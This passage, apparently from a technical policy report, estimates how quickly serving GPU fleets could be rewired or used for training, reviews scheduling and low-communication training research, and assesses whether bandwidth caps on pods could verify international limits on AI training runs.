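Connecting new switches and cables to unused scale-out ports hardly disturbs serving, because users' requests travel over the front-end network. The owner can keep nearly all 144 racks in service until the new network is ready for a full test.

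Installing network cards is more disruptive. If one copy of a model uses all 72 GPUs in a rack, opening a single tray stops the whole rack. Four technicians could install the cards in a rack's 18 trays in 4.5 hours and use the rest of a shift for shutting down, restarting and checking. Five teams of four would finish the 144 racks in 29 shifts. If each rack returned to service after its shift, five racks, or 3.5% of the fleet, would be offline at any time. An owner could hide this small loss of capacity by doing the work when demand is low.

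The tests and the training run take up far more capacity because they need all the racks at once. Users would then have to wait or use other machines. Converge Digest reports that Meta emptied five neighboring data centers and moved their workloads elsewhere to make room for a cluster of 129,000 H100 GPUs. Meta also dug new fiber trenches, quadrupled the network capacity and designed robots to move the racks.

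### How long whole clusters took to build

Documented construction times can serve as rough upper bounds on the time needed for rewiring, because they also cover buildings, power, cooling and the machines. The best-known case is Colossus, which xAI built in a former factory in Memphis. NVIDIA announced in October 2024 that the facility and its 100,000 GPUs had taken 122 days to build, and that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived.

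The cabling estimate is consistent with this. A non-blocking three-layer network for 100,000 GPUs has about 300,000 links. Connecting them at ten minutes each takes 50,000 hours, which 51 technicians working eight hours every day could do in 122 days. A determined owner could therefore rewire 10,368 chips within a few weeks. The 122 days are an upper bound on the work in the building but not on delivery, because they probably exclude much of the time suppliers needed to make the parts.

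Meta's Prometheus cluster in New Albany took longer. Lee and colleagues write that the site was a conventional data center running web traffic two years ago, and that its first phase has since trained Meta's Muse models. The cluster now has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several kinds of building, from ordinary data centers to structures that were put up quickly. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks large data centers by satellite, dates the first land clearing to April 2022 and the roof of a fifth building to June 2025. Meta was adding hundreds of megawatts of new capacity during this time, so the schedule is weak evidence of how fast it could connect machines that were already running.

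## What training work can serving machines do without new wiring?

Without new switches, an owner can still use the racks for work that sends little data between pods. This includes much of model development, because only a large synchronous run needs pods to exchange gradients at every step.

| Work | What a pod receives | What a pod sends |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The model once, then test questions | Answers or scores |
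| Synthetic data | The model once, then prompts | Text |
| Generation for reinforcement learning | New parameters at every update, and tasks | Attempts at the tasks |
| Fine-tuning | A model and a dataset, once | The adjusted model |
| Small experiments | Datasets and settings | Results |

### Work that fits inside one pod

Serving machines can evaluate models and generate synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for training other models. Both tasks are inference, so serving machines already have everything required. Microsoft plans to have its Superintelligence team generate such data on Maia 200 chips for training the company's next models.

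Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. One GB200 rack has enough memory to fine-tune the 671-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. At 40% utilization, the rack processes about 290,000 tokens per second, so a billion-token dataset takes about an hour.

Developers also test new architectures, data and optimizers on small models before using them in a large run. The same rack could train a dense model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens in half an hour, or one with 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens in about 25 hours. The 144 racks could each run a separate experiment at the same time, with no traffic between them. One rack alone would need 1.6 years for the example's full run of 15 trillion tokens.

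### How reinforcement learning divides the work

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Each round has four steps:

1. Generators, which are machines running the current model, produce several attempts at each task. An attempt, or rollout, can include many turns in which the model uses a tool and reads the result.
2. A program or another model scores the attempts.
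3. A central trainer computes gradients from the scored attempts and updates the parameters.
4. The trainer sends the new parameters to the generators.

Only the third step involves a gradient exchange. The generators don't need to communicate with each other, so they can be isolated pods.

Generation needs a third as much arithmetic per token as training, but writing one token at a time leaves the arithmetic units idle much of the time. In *ROSE*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that generation took over 70% of total time when they trained models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on simple games and simulated household chores, using 16 H800 GPUs. In an example from *CTRL* (2026), all GPUs alternate between generation and training. Training takes 39% of the time and switching to the new weights takes 5%, which leaves 56% for generation.

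If these are also the shares of computing capacity, then, ignoring switching, serving machines could make up 59% to 70% of the capacity. The example's 10,368 chips could supply attempts to a trainer with 4,400 to 7,200 similar chips, which would still need a training network. But the split varies widely. Gao and colleagues assigned 16 dedicated GPUs to generation and 32 to training in their main test of the larger model.

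Separate machines can also spend time waiting for each other. In Gao and colleagues' measurements, three quarters of the attempts finished within the first 30% of the generation stage, and many GPUs then waited for a few long attempts to finish. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this idle time as the reason newer systems generate and train simultaneously. The trainer then learns from attempts by a slightly older version of the model, and the systems limit how old that version may be.

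Running generation and training simultaneously on separate GPUs doesn't remove all the waiting. When *CTRL* used two H100 GPUs for generation and two for training, the GPUs were active 83% of the time, compared with 96% when all four did both. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, estimates that using separate machines typically saves 25% to 50% of the time per step. At most, it can double the speed, when generation and training take equally long.

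Both Google and Microsoft intend their inference chips for this work. Gupta and Mugazambi call the TPU 8i a "sampling and serving specialist" (sampling means generation).

### Sending new weights to the generators

At 8 bits per parameter, the example's model is 0.67 TB. The table shows how long one rack takes to receive it. The last column compares that time with 435 s, the shortest average generation time that Gao and colleagues report for their 8-billion-parameter model. With fewer GPUs, generation took up to 607 s.

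| Network | Bandwidth per rack | Time to receive 0.67 TB | Compared with 435 s of generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s per chip, non-blocking | 3.6 TB/s | 0.2 s | 0.04% |
| 7:1 oversubscription | 0.51 TB/s | 1.3 s | 0.3% |
| One 100 Gb/s port per tray | 0.225 TB/s | 3.0 s | 0.7% |
| One 400 Gb/s link per rack | 0.05 TB/s | 13 s | 3% |

A single link per rack is enough at this pace, because receiving the weights every 435 s takes an average of 12 Gb/s. Exchanging gradients at every training step would take about 1,200 times as much bandwidth. Sending the attempts to the trainer would add only about 40 Mb/s per rack if each of the 72 chips processed 9,000 tokens per second and sent eight bytes per token.

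The trainer could become a bottleneck if it sent a separate copy of the weights to every rack. For 144 racks that would be 97 TB, which takes 27 s even at 3.6 TB/s. The racks can instead pass the weights along a chain. If the trainer splits the model into 1 GB pieces and every rack forwards each piece as soon as it arrives, the last rack has the whole model after about 16 s, even with one link per rack.

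Real transfers can be much slower than the link speed suggests. Gao and colleagues measured transfers that took up to 145 s, even over 400 Gb/s InfiniBand. A single link of that speed could carry 7 TB in 145 s, so software probably took up most of the time. Similarly, *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 1.2 s per step for copying the weights of a model with only 1.7 billion parameters.

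More frequent weight updates leave less time to transfer each one. *What Broke & Why* calls the transfer time negligible, because sending 27 GB at 30 GB/s would take about 1 s, while generation took about 11 s. But if the 671-billion-parameter model were also updated every 11 s, a rack with one link would spend more time receiving the weights than using them.

One remedy is to send only the weights that have changed. Gao and colleagues found that more than 95% of the weights were identical between one update and the next. They attribute this to training methods that keep each update small. Rounding to 16 bits probably contributes too, since it erases very small changes. By sending only the changes, their system kept transfers within 20 s on a 20 Gb/s connection. In the example, if 5% of the weights changed and each change took five bytes, a rack would receive 0.17 TB, which takes 3.4 s over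 one link.

The system can also hide part of the delay. *RollArt* (2025) describes software for separate generation and training clusters. The software pauses generation to load new weights, rebuilds the KV caches of unfinished attempts, and resumes those attempts. Meanwhile, the trainer works on the next batch.

### Lending idle serving machines

The idea of lending serving machines to training jobs when user demand is low predates today's large models. *Aryl* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) and its revised version, *Lyra* (2023), describe a scheduler for two clusters at ByteDance, one with 3,544 GPUs for training and one with 4,160 for serving. The share of serving GPUs in use varied between 42% and 95%, while training jobs waited an average of more than 50 minutes to start.

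The scheduler lends whole servers:

1. Every five minutes, it checks how many servers the serving side can spare. A small neural network predicts demand for the next five minutes, and 2% of the serving capacity always stays in reserve.
2. It gives the spare servers to jobs that can run on any type of GPU, about 21% of the total, and prefers jobs that can grow or shrink while running.
3. When the serving side needs servers back, the scheduler first shrinks the flexible jobs. If that doesn't free enough servers, it stops other jobs.

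The scheduler gives each server a score to choose which jobs to stop. A server that runs half of a two-server job scores 1/2, and one that runs halves of two such jobs scores 1. The scheduler takes back the server with the lowest score and stops its jobs on every server they use, which lowers the scores of those other servers. It then repeats the calculation.

Li and colleagues simulated Lyra with a 15-day record of 50,390 jobs:

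| Method | Average wait | Average time from submission to completion |
|---|---|---|
| No lending, fixed job sizes | 3,072 s | 16,610 s |
| Lending only | 2,212 s | 12,947 s |
| Lending and flexible job sizes | 2,010 s | 11,236 s |

With both methods, the share of all GPUs in use rose from 52% to 65%. In a test on 64 real GPUs, the average completion time fell by a factor of 1.22. Stopping a job and restarting it elsewhere took 63 s on average.

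In *Aryl*, Li and colleagues lend servers only between clusters in the same data center, to keep bandwidth high, so they did not test lending over slow networks. Their scheduler also assumes that a flexible job speeds up in proportion to its number of GPUs. When they instead made such jobs lose 10% of their speed with each expansion beyond the middle of their range, the average completion time rose by 12%. The flexible jobs trained models such as BERT, which are tiny by current standards. The results therefore support lending to many small jobs, but are weak evidence about one job that spans a fleet.

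Recent systems lend to generators instead. Gao and colleagues keep the serving model and the reinforcement-learning model on the same GPUs. When they replayed a day of user requests on eight H800 GPUs, serving used only 18.9% of the computing capacity on average. Before admitting a piece of generation work on machines that read prompts, their system calculates how long each waiting user request can be delayed:

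**slack = arrival time + latency target − current time − predicted processing time**

Suppose the target is 100 milliseconds, a request has waited for 30, and reading its prompt takes 40. That leaves 30 milliseconds of slack, so a 20-millisecond piece of generation work can run first. If user traffic surges and serving needs more memory, the system halves the cache space for generation and moves the affected attempts to other GPUs.

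The tests used 16 to 48 dedicated GPUs and up to 64 borrowed ones, with a 200 Gb/s Ethernet link between the clusters. Training throughput was 1.3 to 3.3 times that of systems without borrowed GPUs, and serving still met its latency targets. The difference in throughput partly reflects the larger number of GPUs, but the owner had already paid for the extra ones.

*ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied a week of traffic on 1,100 Ant Group GPUs that served rarely used models. If a model's GPUs became available after one minute without a request, about 38% of GPU-time could go to other work. This is an upper limit because it assumes unlimited demand for the freed GPUs and ignores some placement constraints.

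The estimate also depends on returning the GPUs quickly. The ModelLess system keeps an idle model's weights in the server's ordinary memory. It can restart a large model on eight GPUs in about 4 seconds, compared with more than four minutes for a cold start. If every restart took four minutes, less than 8% of GPU-time could be lent without making too many users wait.

Idle periods on serving GPUs vary widely in length. Periods of at least an hour made up 59% of the idle GPU-time, but the median period lasted only 62 s, and each GPU had to return to serving users about 99 times a day. If the example's 10,368 GPUs served such models in independent groups of eight, some group would have to return every 0.7 s. Lending a group only after half an hour without requests would reduce this to one return every 24 s, but each return would still stop a synchronous job running across the fleet. Generators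 can tolerate the interruptions because an unfinished attempt can pause or move without delaying the others.

A popular model has steadier traffic, so its operator could direct nighttime requests to some racks and lend out the rest for hours. Shi and colleagues have not yet tested reinforcement learning on their system end to end, so their results support lending only for work such as batch requests.

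### Synchronizing less often

Pods can also use a training method that exchanges data less often. In DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for *H* steps. The groups then average their changes, and a second optimizer applies the average to a shared model. This cuts traffic by a factor of about *H*. Newer versions send a different part of the model at each step to avoid bursts of traffic. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) also lets groups continue without waiting for slow ones. By the paper's calculation, a 5-billion-parameter model trained across eight data centers with one-second steps needs 183 Gb/s to reach 90% utilization with ordinary data parallelism, 3 Gb/s with *H* = 24, and 0.75 Gb/s if the changes are also rounded to 4 bits.

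In the 144-rack example, *H* = 24 would reduce the traffic per rack from 2.67 TB to 0.11 TB per step. Sending this would take 0.5 s with one 100 Gb/s port per tray, and 2.2 s with one link per rack, or 0.6 s over that link at 4 bits. Since the computation takes 1.43 s, the network would no longer have to slow training in any of the three thin-network cases.

How much quality drops depends on how long the copies train separately. With eight groups and *H* = 24, a 9-billion-parameter model from Douillard and colleagues averaged 68.0 on text tests and 55.3 on image tests, versus 67.8 and 56.2 for ordinary training. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that longer intervals do more harm because the copies drift apart, which makes their average less useful. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 18.7 with *H* = 100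 to 28.2 with *H* = 1,000. Such long intervals had little effect on a model with 160 million parameters but noticeably harmed models with 600 million and 1.5 billion.

According to *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), earlier work trained models of up to 10 billion parameters with as little as 1/500 of the usual communication. Douillard and colleagues trained a 12-billion-parameter model in eight groups across four regions of the United States, at about the same speed as in a single data center. Ordinary data parallelism between the same sites was more than 10 times slower, but they had not reserved the extra bandwidth for it that a planned run would have.

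Infrequent synchronization also suits machines that are available only part of the time. Douillard and colleagues simulated a day-night cycle in which four more groups sometimes joined four permanent ones. Training finished in 75% of the original time with no clear loss of quality, while data parallelism gained nothing. *Not Every Sync Is Safe* (2026) proposes timing the exchanges so that they don't disturb users' requests on the same infrastructure.

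Network topology is therefore not a hard limit on pooling serving machines, because the losses calculated for thin links apply to training that combines gradients at every step, and an owner can choose a method that doesn't. But Douillard and colleagues tested at most 16 groups, and with 16 a 2-billion-parameter model did slightly worse. The example's 144 isolated racks would have to be 144 groups, because they lack the fast links needed to combine 18 racks into each of eight groups. Larger pods fit the tested range better, since eight TPU 8i pods contain 8,192 active chips. Even with those pods, training the 671-billion-parameter model would apply the method to a model more than 50 times as large as the one in the 12-billion-parameter run.

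## Could capped links show that a serving fleet is not training a large model?

The losses on thin links could also help verify limits on training. Suppose two governments agree not to train models above a certain size but want to keep serving the models they already have. Each needs evidence of how the other uses its chips, but neither wants to show inspectors its code or model weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) outlines six largely independent sources of such evidence, ranging from security features in the chips to whistleblowers. One is the network tap, a device that intercepts data passing between chips so that inspectors can check it against the uses the owner has declared. A bandwidth cap would be simpler, because inspectors would need to know only how much data can leave a pod, not what the data contains.

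### From fixed sets to capped pods

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024 as the "fixed set". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a pod whose chips could exchange data quickly with each other but only very slowly with anything outside. Security hardware would disable the chips if it detected an unauthorized change. In a looser version, each chip checks the cryptographic identity of every chip it communicates with, and a regulator can raise or lower how many chips it may connect to. Repairs are a problem for the fixed set because chips in large clusters fail regularly and every replacement would need authorization.

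Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, adapted the idea to chips already in use by putting the limit in the network equipment. A physical switch on the equipment would set the limit to one of two speeds, for example 1 Mb/s or 400 Gb/s. Inspectors and security cameras could confirm the switch's position without access to the chips' software. Scher and Thiergart thought the equipment could be ready in less than two years.

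### How Scher and Thiergart chose a limit

Their example is Llama 3.1 405B on pods of 128 H100 GPUs, the number Meta used for one copy of the model during most of its training. The calculation has four steps:

1. The gradient takes up about 0.81 TB at 16 bits per value, and a training step lasts 6.2 s. Each pod must therefore send and receive 131 GB/s.
2. In Meta's serving tests, 16 GPUs read about 5,000 prompt tokens per second, which would be 40,000 for 128 GPUs. Identifying one of the model's 128,000 possible tokens takes 17 bits, so a serving pod needs 85 KB/s.
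3. Some training methods communicate less. If pods exchanged data a hundredth as often and compressed it by a factor of 100, training would need only 13.1 MB/s.
4. To make even this kind of training about 100 times slower, the cap should be about 125 KB/s, or 1 Mb/s, in each direction.

In this example, ordinary training needs 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as serving, and the training method that needs the least bandwidth still needs about 150 times as much. Scher and Thiergart present the 1 Mb/s figure as an illustration and leave determining the real limit to future work with AI developers.

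They also calculated that, with pipeline parallelism, a model with 5,000 numbers per activation could process only 12.5 tokens per second through a 1 Mb/s link. Compressing the activations by a factor of 100 would raise this to 1,250 tokens per second, still about 2,000 times slower than Meta's training run.

### The 2026 prototype

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) measured the difference in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, a project that Scher supervised. They used two servers, each with two A100 GPUs, joined by a 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. Software on each server recorded the traffic and raised an alarm when it exceeded a threshold.

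| Work | Model | Traffic between servers |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Llama 3.1 8B and a 3.7-billion-parameter Mixtral | 2 to 3 GB/s on average, and about 1 GB/s in another test |
| Writing text | Llama 2 70B | About 10 KB/s |
| Generating images | Stable Diffusion XL | Peaks of about 700 KB/s |
| Generating video | Wan2.2 | Less than for images |
| Training with an exchange every 500 steps | Llama 3.1 8B | Bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s, with almost nothing in between |

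The serving figures exclude the initial loading of the model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a cap of 1 MB/s, eight times the limit in the 2024 example. Their ordinary training run moved more than 10 TB between the servers, a transfer that takes about an hour and a half at 2 GB/s but almost four months at 1 MB/s.

The run with infrequent exchanges moved about 100 GB, which would take 28 hours under the cap. If it lasted as long as the ordinary run, it averaged about 20 MB/s, so the cap would have slowed it roughly 20-fold even if the traffic had been perfectly steady. That is a much weaker deterrent than the 2,000-fold slowdown for ordinary training.

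The report lists several limits. The models were small, the serving tests didn't use KV caching, and production systems combine more kinds of parallelism. The tests also left out researchers' experiments and non-AI work such as weather simulation, which use the same chips. A cap can't be used to tell one served model from another, and it doesn't prevent training inside a pod. The prototype runs entirely on the owner's machines, so a determined owner could get around it, and an agreement between rivals would need more secure equipment.

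### What a full-size rack would send

None of the serving tests spread a model over several pods. The 70-billion-parameter text model ran on one server, so the link between the servers carried little more than requests and answers. The prototype therefore supports using the cap when copies of a model run independently, but it provides little evidence about fleets that divide one copy or its work among pods.

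The next table shows the estimated traffic leaving a rack of 72 chips. The serving rows assume 9,000 to 10,000 tokens per second per chip and, where the estimate depends on the model, DeepSeek-V3. The training rows show the bandwidth that the earlier 144-rack example would need to keep its chips busy.

| Traffic leaving the rack | Average rate | Multiple of 1 MB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Text, at two bytes per token | 1.4 MB/s | 1.4 |
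| Images, at the prototype's peak rate per GPU | 25 MB/s | 25 |
| Training with 1/10,000 of the usual traffic | 190 MB/s | 190 |
| Activations, if a served model spans several racks | 9 GB/s | 9,000 |
| Training that exchanges 4-bit changes every 24 steps | 19 GB/s | 19,000 |
| KV caches, if other racks write the answers | 45 GB/s | 45,000 |
| Training that exchanges gradients at every step | 1.9 TB/s | 1.9 million |

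The figure for text, which is Sarbakysh and Moskvin's own estimate, exceeds the cap they propose. It is also 11 times the limit in the 2024 example, mainly because that example assumed only about 300 tokens per second per GPU. Compression to four bits per token would solve this problem, because the rack would then need only 0.36 MB/s.

Images are harder to accommodate because image files are usually already compressed. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting many pods to text and more closely supervising those that handle images.

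The main difficulty is in the middle of the table, where the bandwidth needs of serving and training overlap. A cap high enough for racks to pass KV caches to each other would also let them train at full speed with an exchange every 24 steps. A cap can therefore separate the two uses only if each pod holds a complete copy of the model and doesn't send its KV caches to other pods.

Many operators would have to change their systems to meet that condition. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, says the standard architecture for large-scale serving processes prompts and generates answers on separate machines. The researchers measured how quickly a server with eight H200 GPUs produces the KV caches it would have to send to another machine. Across six models and prompts of 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, the rate was between 0.8 and 60 Gb/s. Even the lowest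 rate, equal to 100 MB/s, is 100 times the 1 MB/s cap. At that cap, the 7 GB cache for a 100,000-token prompt in DeepSeek-V3 would take about two hours to move.

An operator with 72-GPU racks could use some of a rack's GPUs to process prompts and others to generate answers, so that caches never leave the rack. A pod made up of a single eight-GPU server would have far fewer GPUs to divide this way. With either pod size, the operator would also have to stop sending caches to shared storage outside the pod, or include that storage in the pod and let inspectors check it.

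### Loading a model

A new model has to enter the pod through the same capped link. Scher and Thiergart point out that Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days to load at 1 Mb/s. Even at 1 MB/s, which is eight times faster, the 671-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would take almost eight days at 8 bits per parameter.

They would therefore let the operator turn the switch to high bandwidth occasionally, for example once every 48 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts, or loading weights from a server trusted by the inspectors, which first checks whether the model is permitted. Loading also sends data in only one direction, whereas training has to send it in both.

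An opening every 48 hours would be of little use for training, because the racks in the example would complete about 120,000 steps between openings, and a gap of 1,000 steps already harmed some models. The greater drawback would be for the operator, which might have to wait up to two days to replace a model after finding a serious fault, unless the agreement allowed emergency openings or the pod already held an older version.

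### How large a pod can be

A cap on a pod's outside links cannot show whether the chips inside are training a model together, so the pod has to be too small to complete a forbidden training run by itself. A 128-chip pod is plausibly small enough, since it would have needed about 128 times as long as Meta's 16,384 GPUs to train Llama 3.1 405B.

The size also fits current GPU racks. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026) puts the practical limit for pods with electrical links at one rack of roughly 72 to 144 GPUs. But it proposes optical links for pods of more than 1,152 GPUs, and some serving fleets already have pods that large.

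For these fleets, capping the links between pods may prove very little. At the speeds estimated earlier, one TPU 8i pod with 1,024 active chips could finish the example training run of 15 trillion tokens in about 37 days, and one Ironwood pod with 9,216 chips could finish it in less than five, without sending any gradients outside the pod. An agreement that forbade runs of this size would have to require operators to divide such pods into smaller ones, and inspectors would need assurance that the pods stayed divided.

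Larger pods also make it harder to choose a cap, because they narrow the gap between serving and training traffic. A pod of 1,024 chips needs about 20 MB/s to serve text alone, but its gradient is no larger than that of a 72-chip rack. If the example's 10,368 chips formed ten such pods, ordinary training would need about 80,000 times as much bandwidth as serving, compared with 1.3 million times for the racks. With the 10,000-fold reduction in training traffic, the ratio would be about eight for the pods, compared with 130 for the racks.

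### What operators would pay

Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that the prototype's software requires a few person-weeks of engineering and no new equipment. A version that a foreign government could trust would also need special switches, cameras and regular inspections.

Lost efficiency could cost more. *Prefill-as-a-Service* reports a case study in which an internal trillion-parameter model ran with long prompts sent to a separate cluster of faster chips, which returned the caches over ordinary Ethernet. Throughput was 54% higher than with a conventional single cluster, and about 15% higher at equal cost. A 1 MB/s cap would rule out this design. The 15% comes from one company's traffic and hardware, so it is only a rough guide to what others would lose. Operators of very large mixture-of-experts models could lose more if they had to shrink their pods, since these models run more efficiently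 on larger groups of chips.

Operators would also lose the flexibility to use the same racks for serving by day and large-scale training by night, which is what the cap is meant to prevent. Scher and Thiergart note that network equipment is easy to change, which makes it easy to adjust the limits but also to abandon the agreement. A company that keeps its full scale-out network behind the caps could return to training within days, while one that removes the network might need months to obtain new parts.

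### Training methods that communicate less

The main objection to caps is that training may not always need so much communication. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites research at Google DeepMind that cut distributed training traffic about a hundredfold. It concludes that limits on links may help in the near term but have increasingly questionable long-term value.

Later results strengthen the objection. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections. Each participant had at least eight B200 GPUs and sent heavily compressed summaries of its changes to the model. *SPICE* (2026) tested another low-communication method on eight GPUs, with models of 134 and 551 million parameters. Training speed hardly changed when bandwidth fell from 10 to 1 Gb/s.

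However, 1 Gb/s is 125 times the cap proposed in the prototype and 1,000 times the cap in the 2024 example, so a method that works over the internet can still be far too slow under a cap designed for text. Scher and Thiergart's limit already assumes a 10,000-fold reduction in traffic, and they think further improvements are unlikely to close the gap between gradient traffic and token traffic. They calculated the 10,000 by multiplying savings from separate studies, some of them on small models or fine-tuning, and they call it a large source of error.

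With the same reduction applied to the 144 racks, each step at 1 MB/s would take about 267 s instead of 1.43 s, and the full run would last more than two years. A single rack would finish sooner, in 1.6 years, so connecting all 144 would be pointless. The cap would stop working if methods achieved a further 100-fold reduction at this scale without harming the model, because the racks could then train at about half their full speed.

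*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls bandwidth limits "technically contentious" and finds no quantitative analysis of which thresholds would stop frontier training while allowing legitimate high-performance computing. The 2024 calculation is a start for text serving, but it doesn't cover scientific computing or the newer kinds of serving.

Reinforcement learning could also weaken the evidence, because most of the work may be generating text, which the cap permits. The servers that generate the text still need updated weights, though. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that these updates could omit about 95% of the values when training a model with 7 billion parameters. At that sparsity and five bytes per remaining value, an update at 1 MB/s would take about half an hour for that model and about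 two days for the 671-billion-parameter model. The cap would therefore hinder frequent updates much more for very large models than for small ones. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested neither reinforcement learning nor fine-tuning that changes only a small fraction of the weights, and they warn that caps may not be effective against either.
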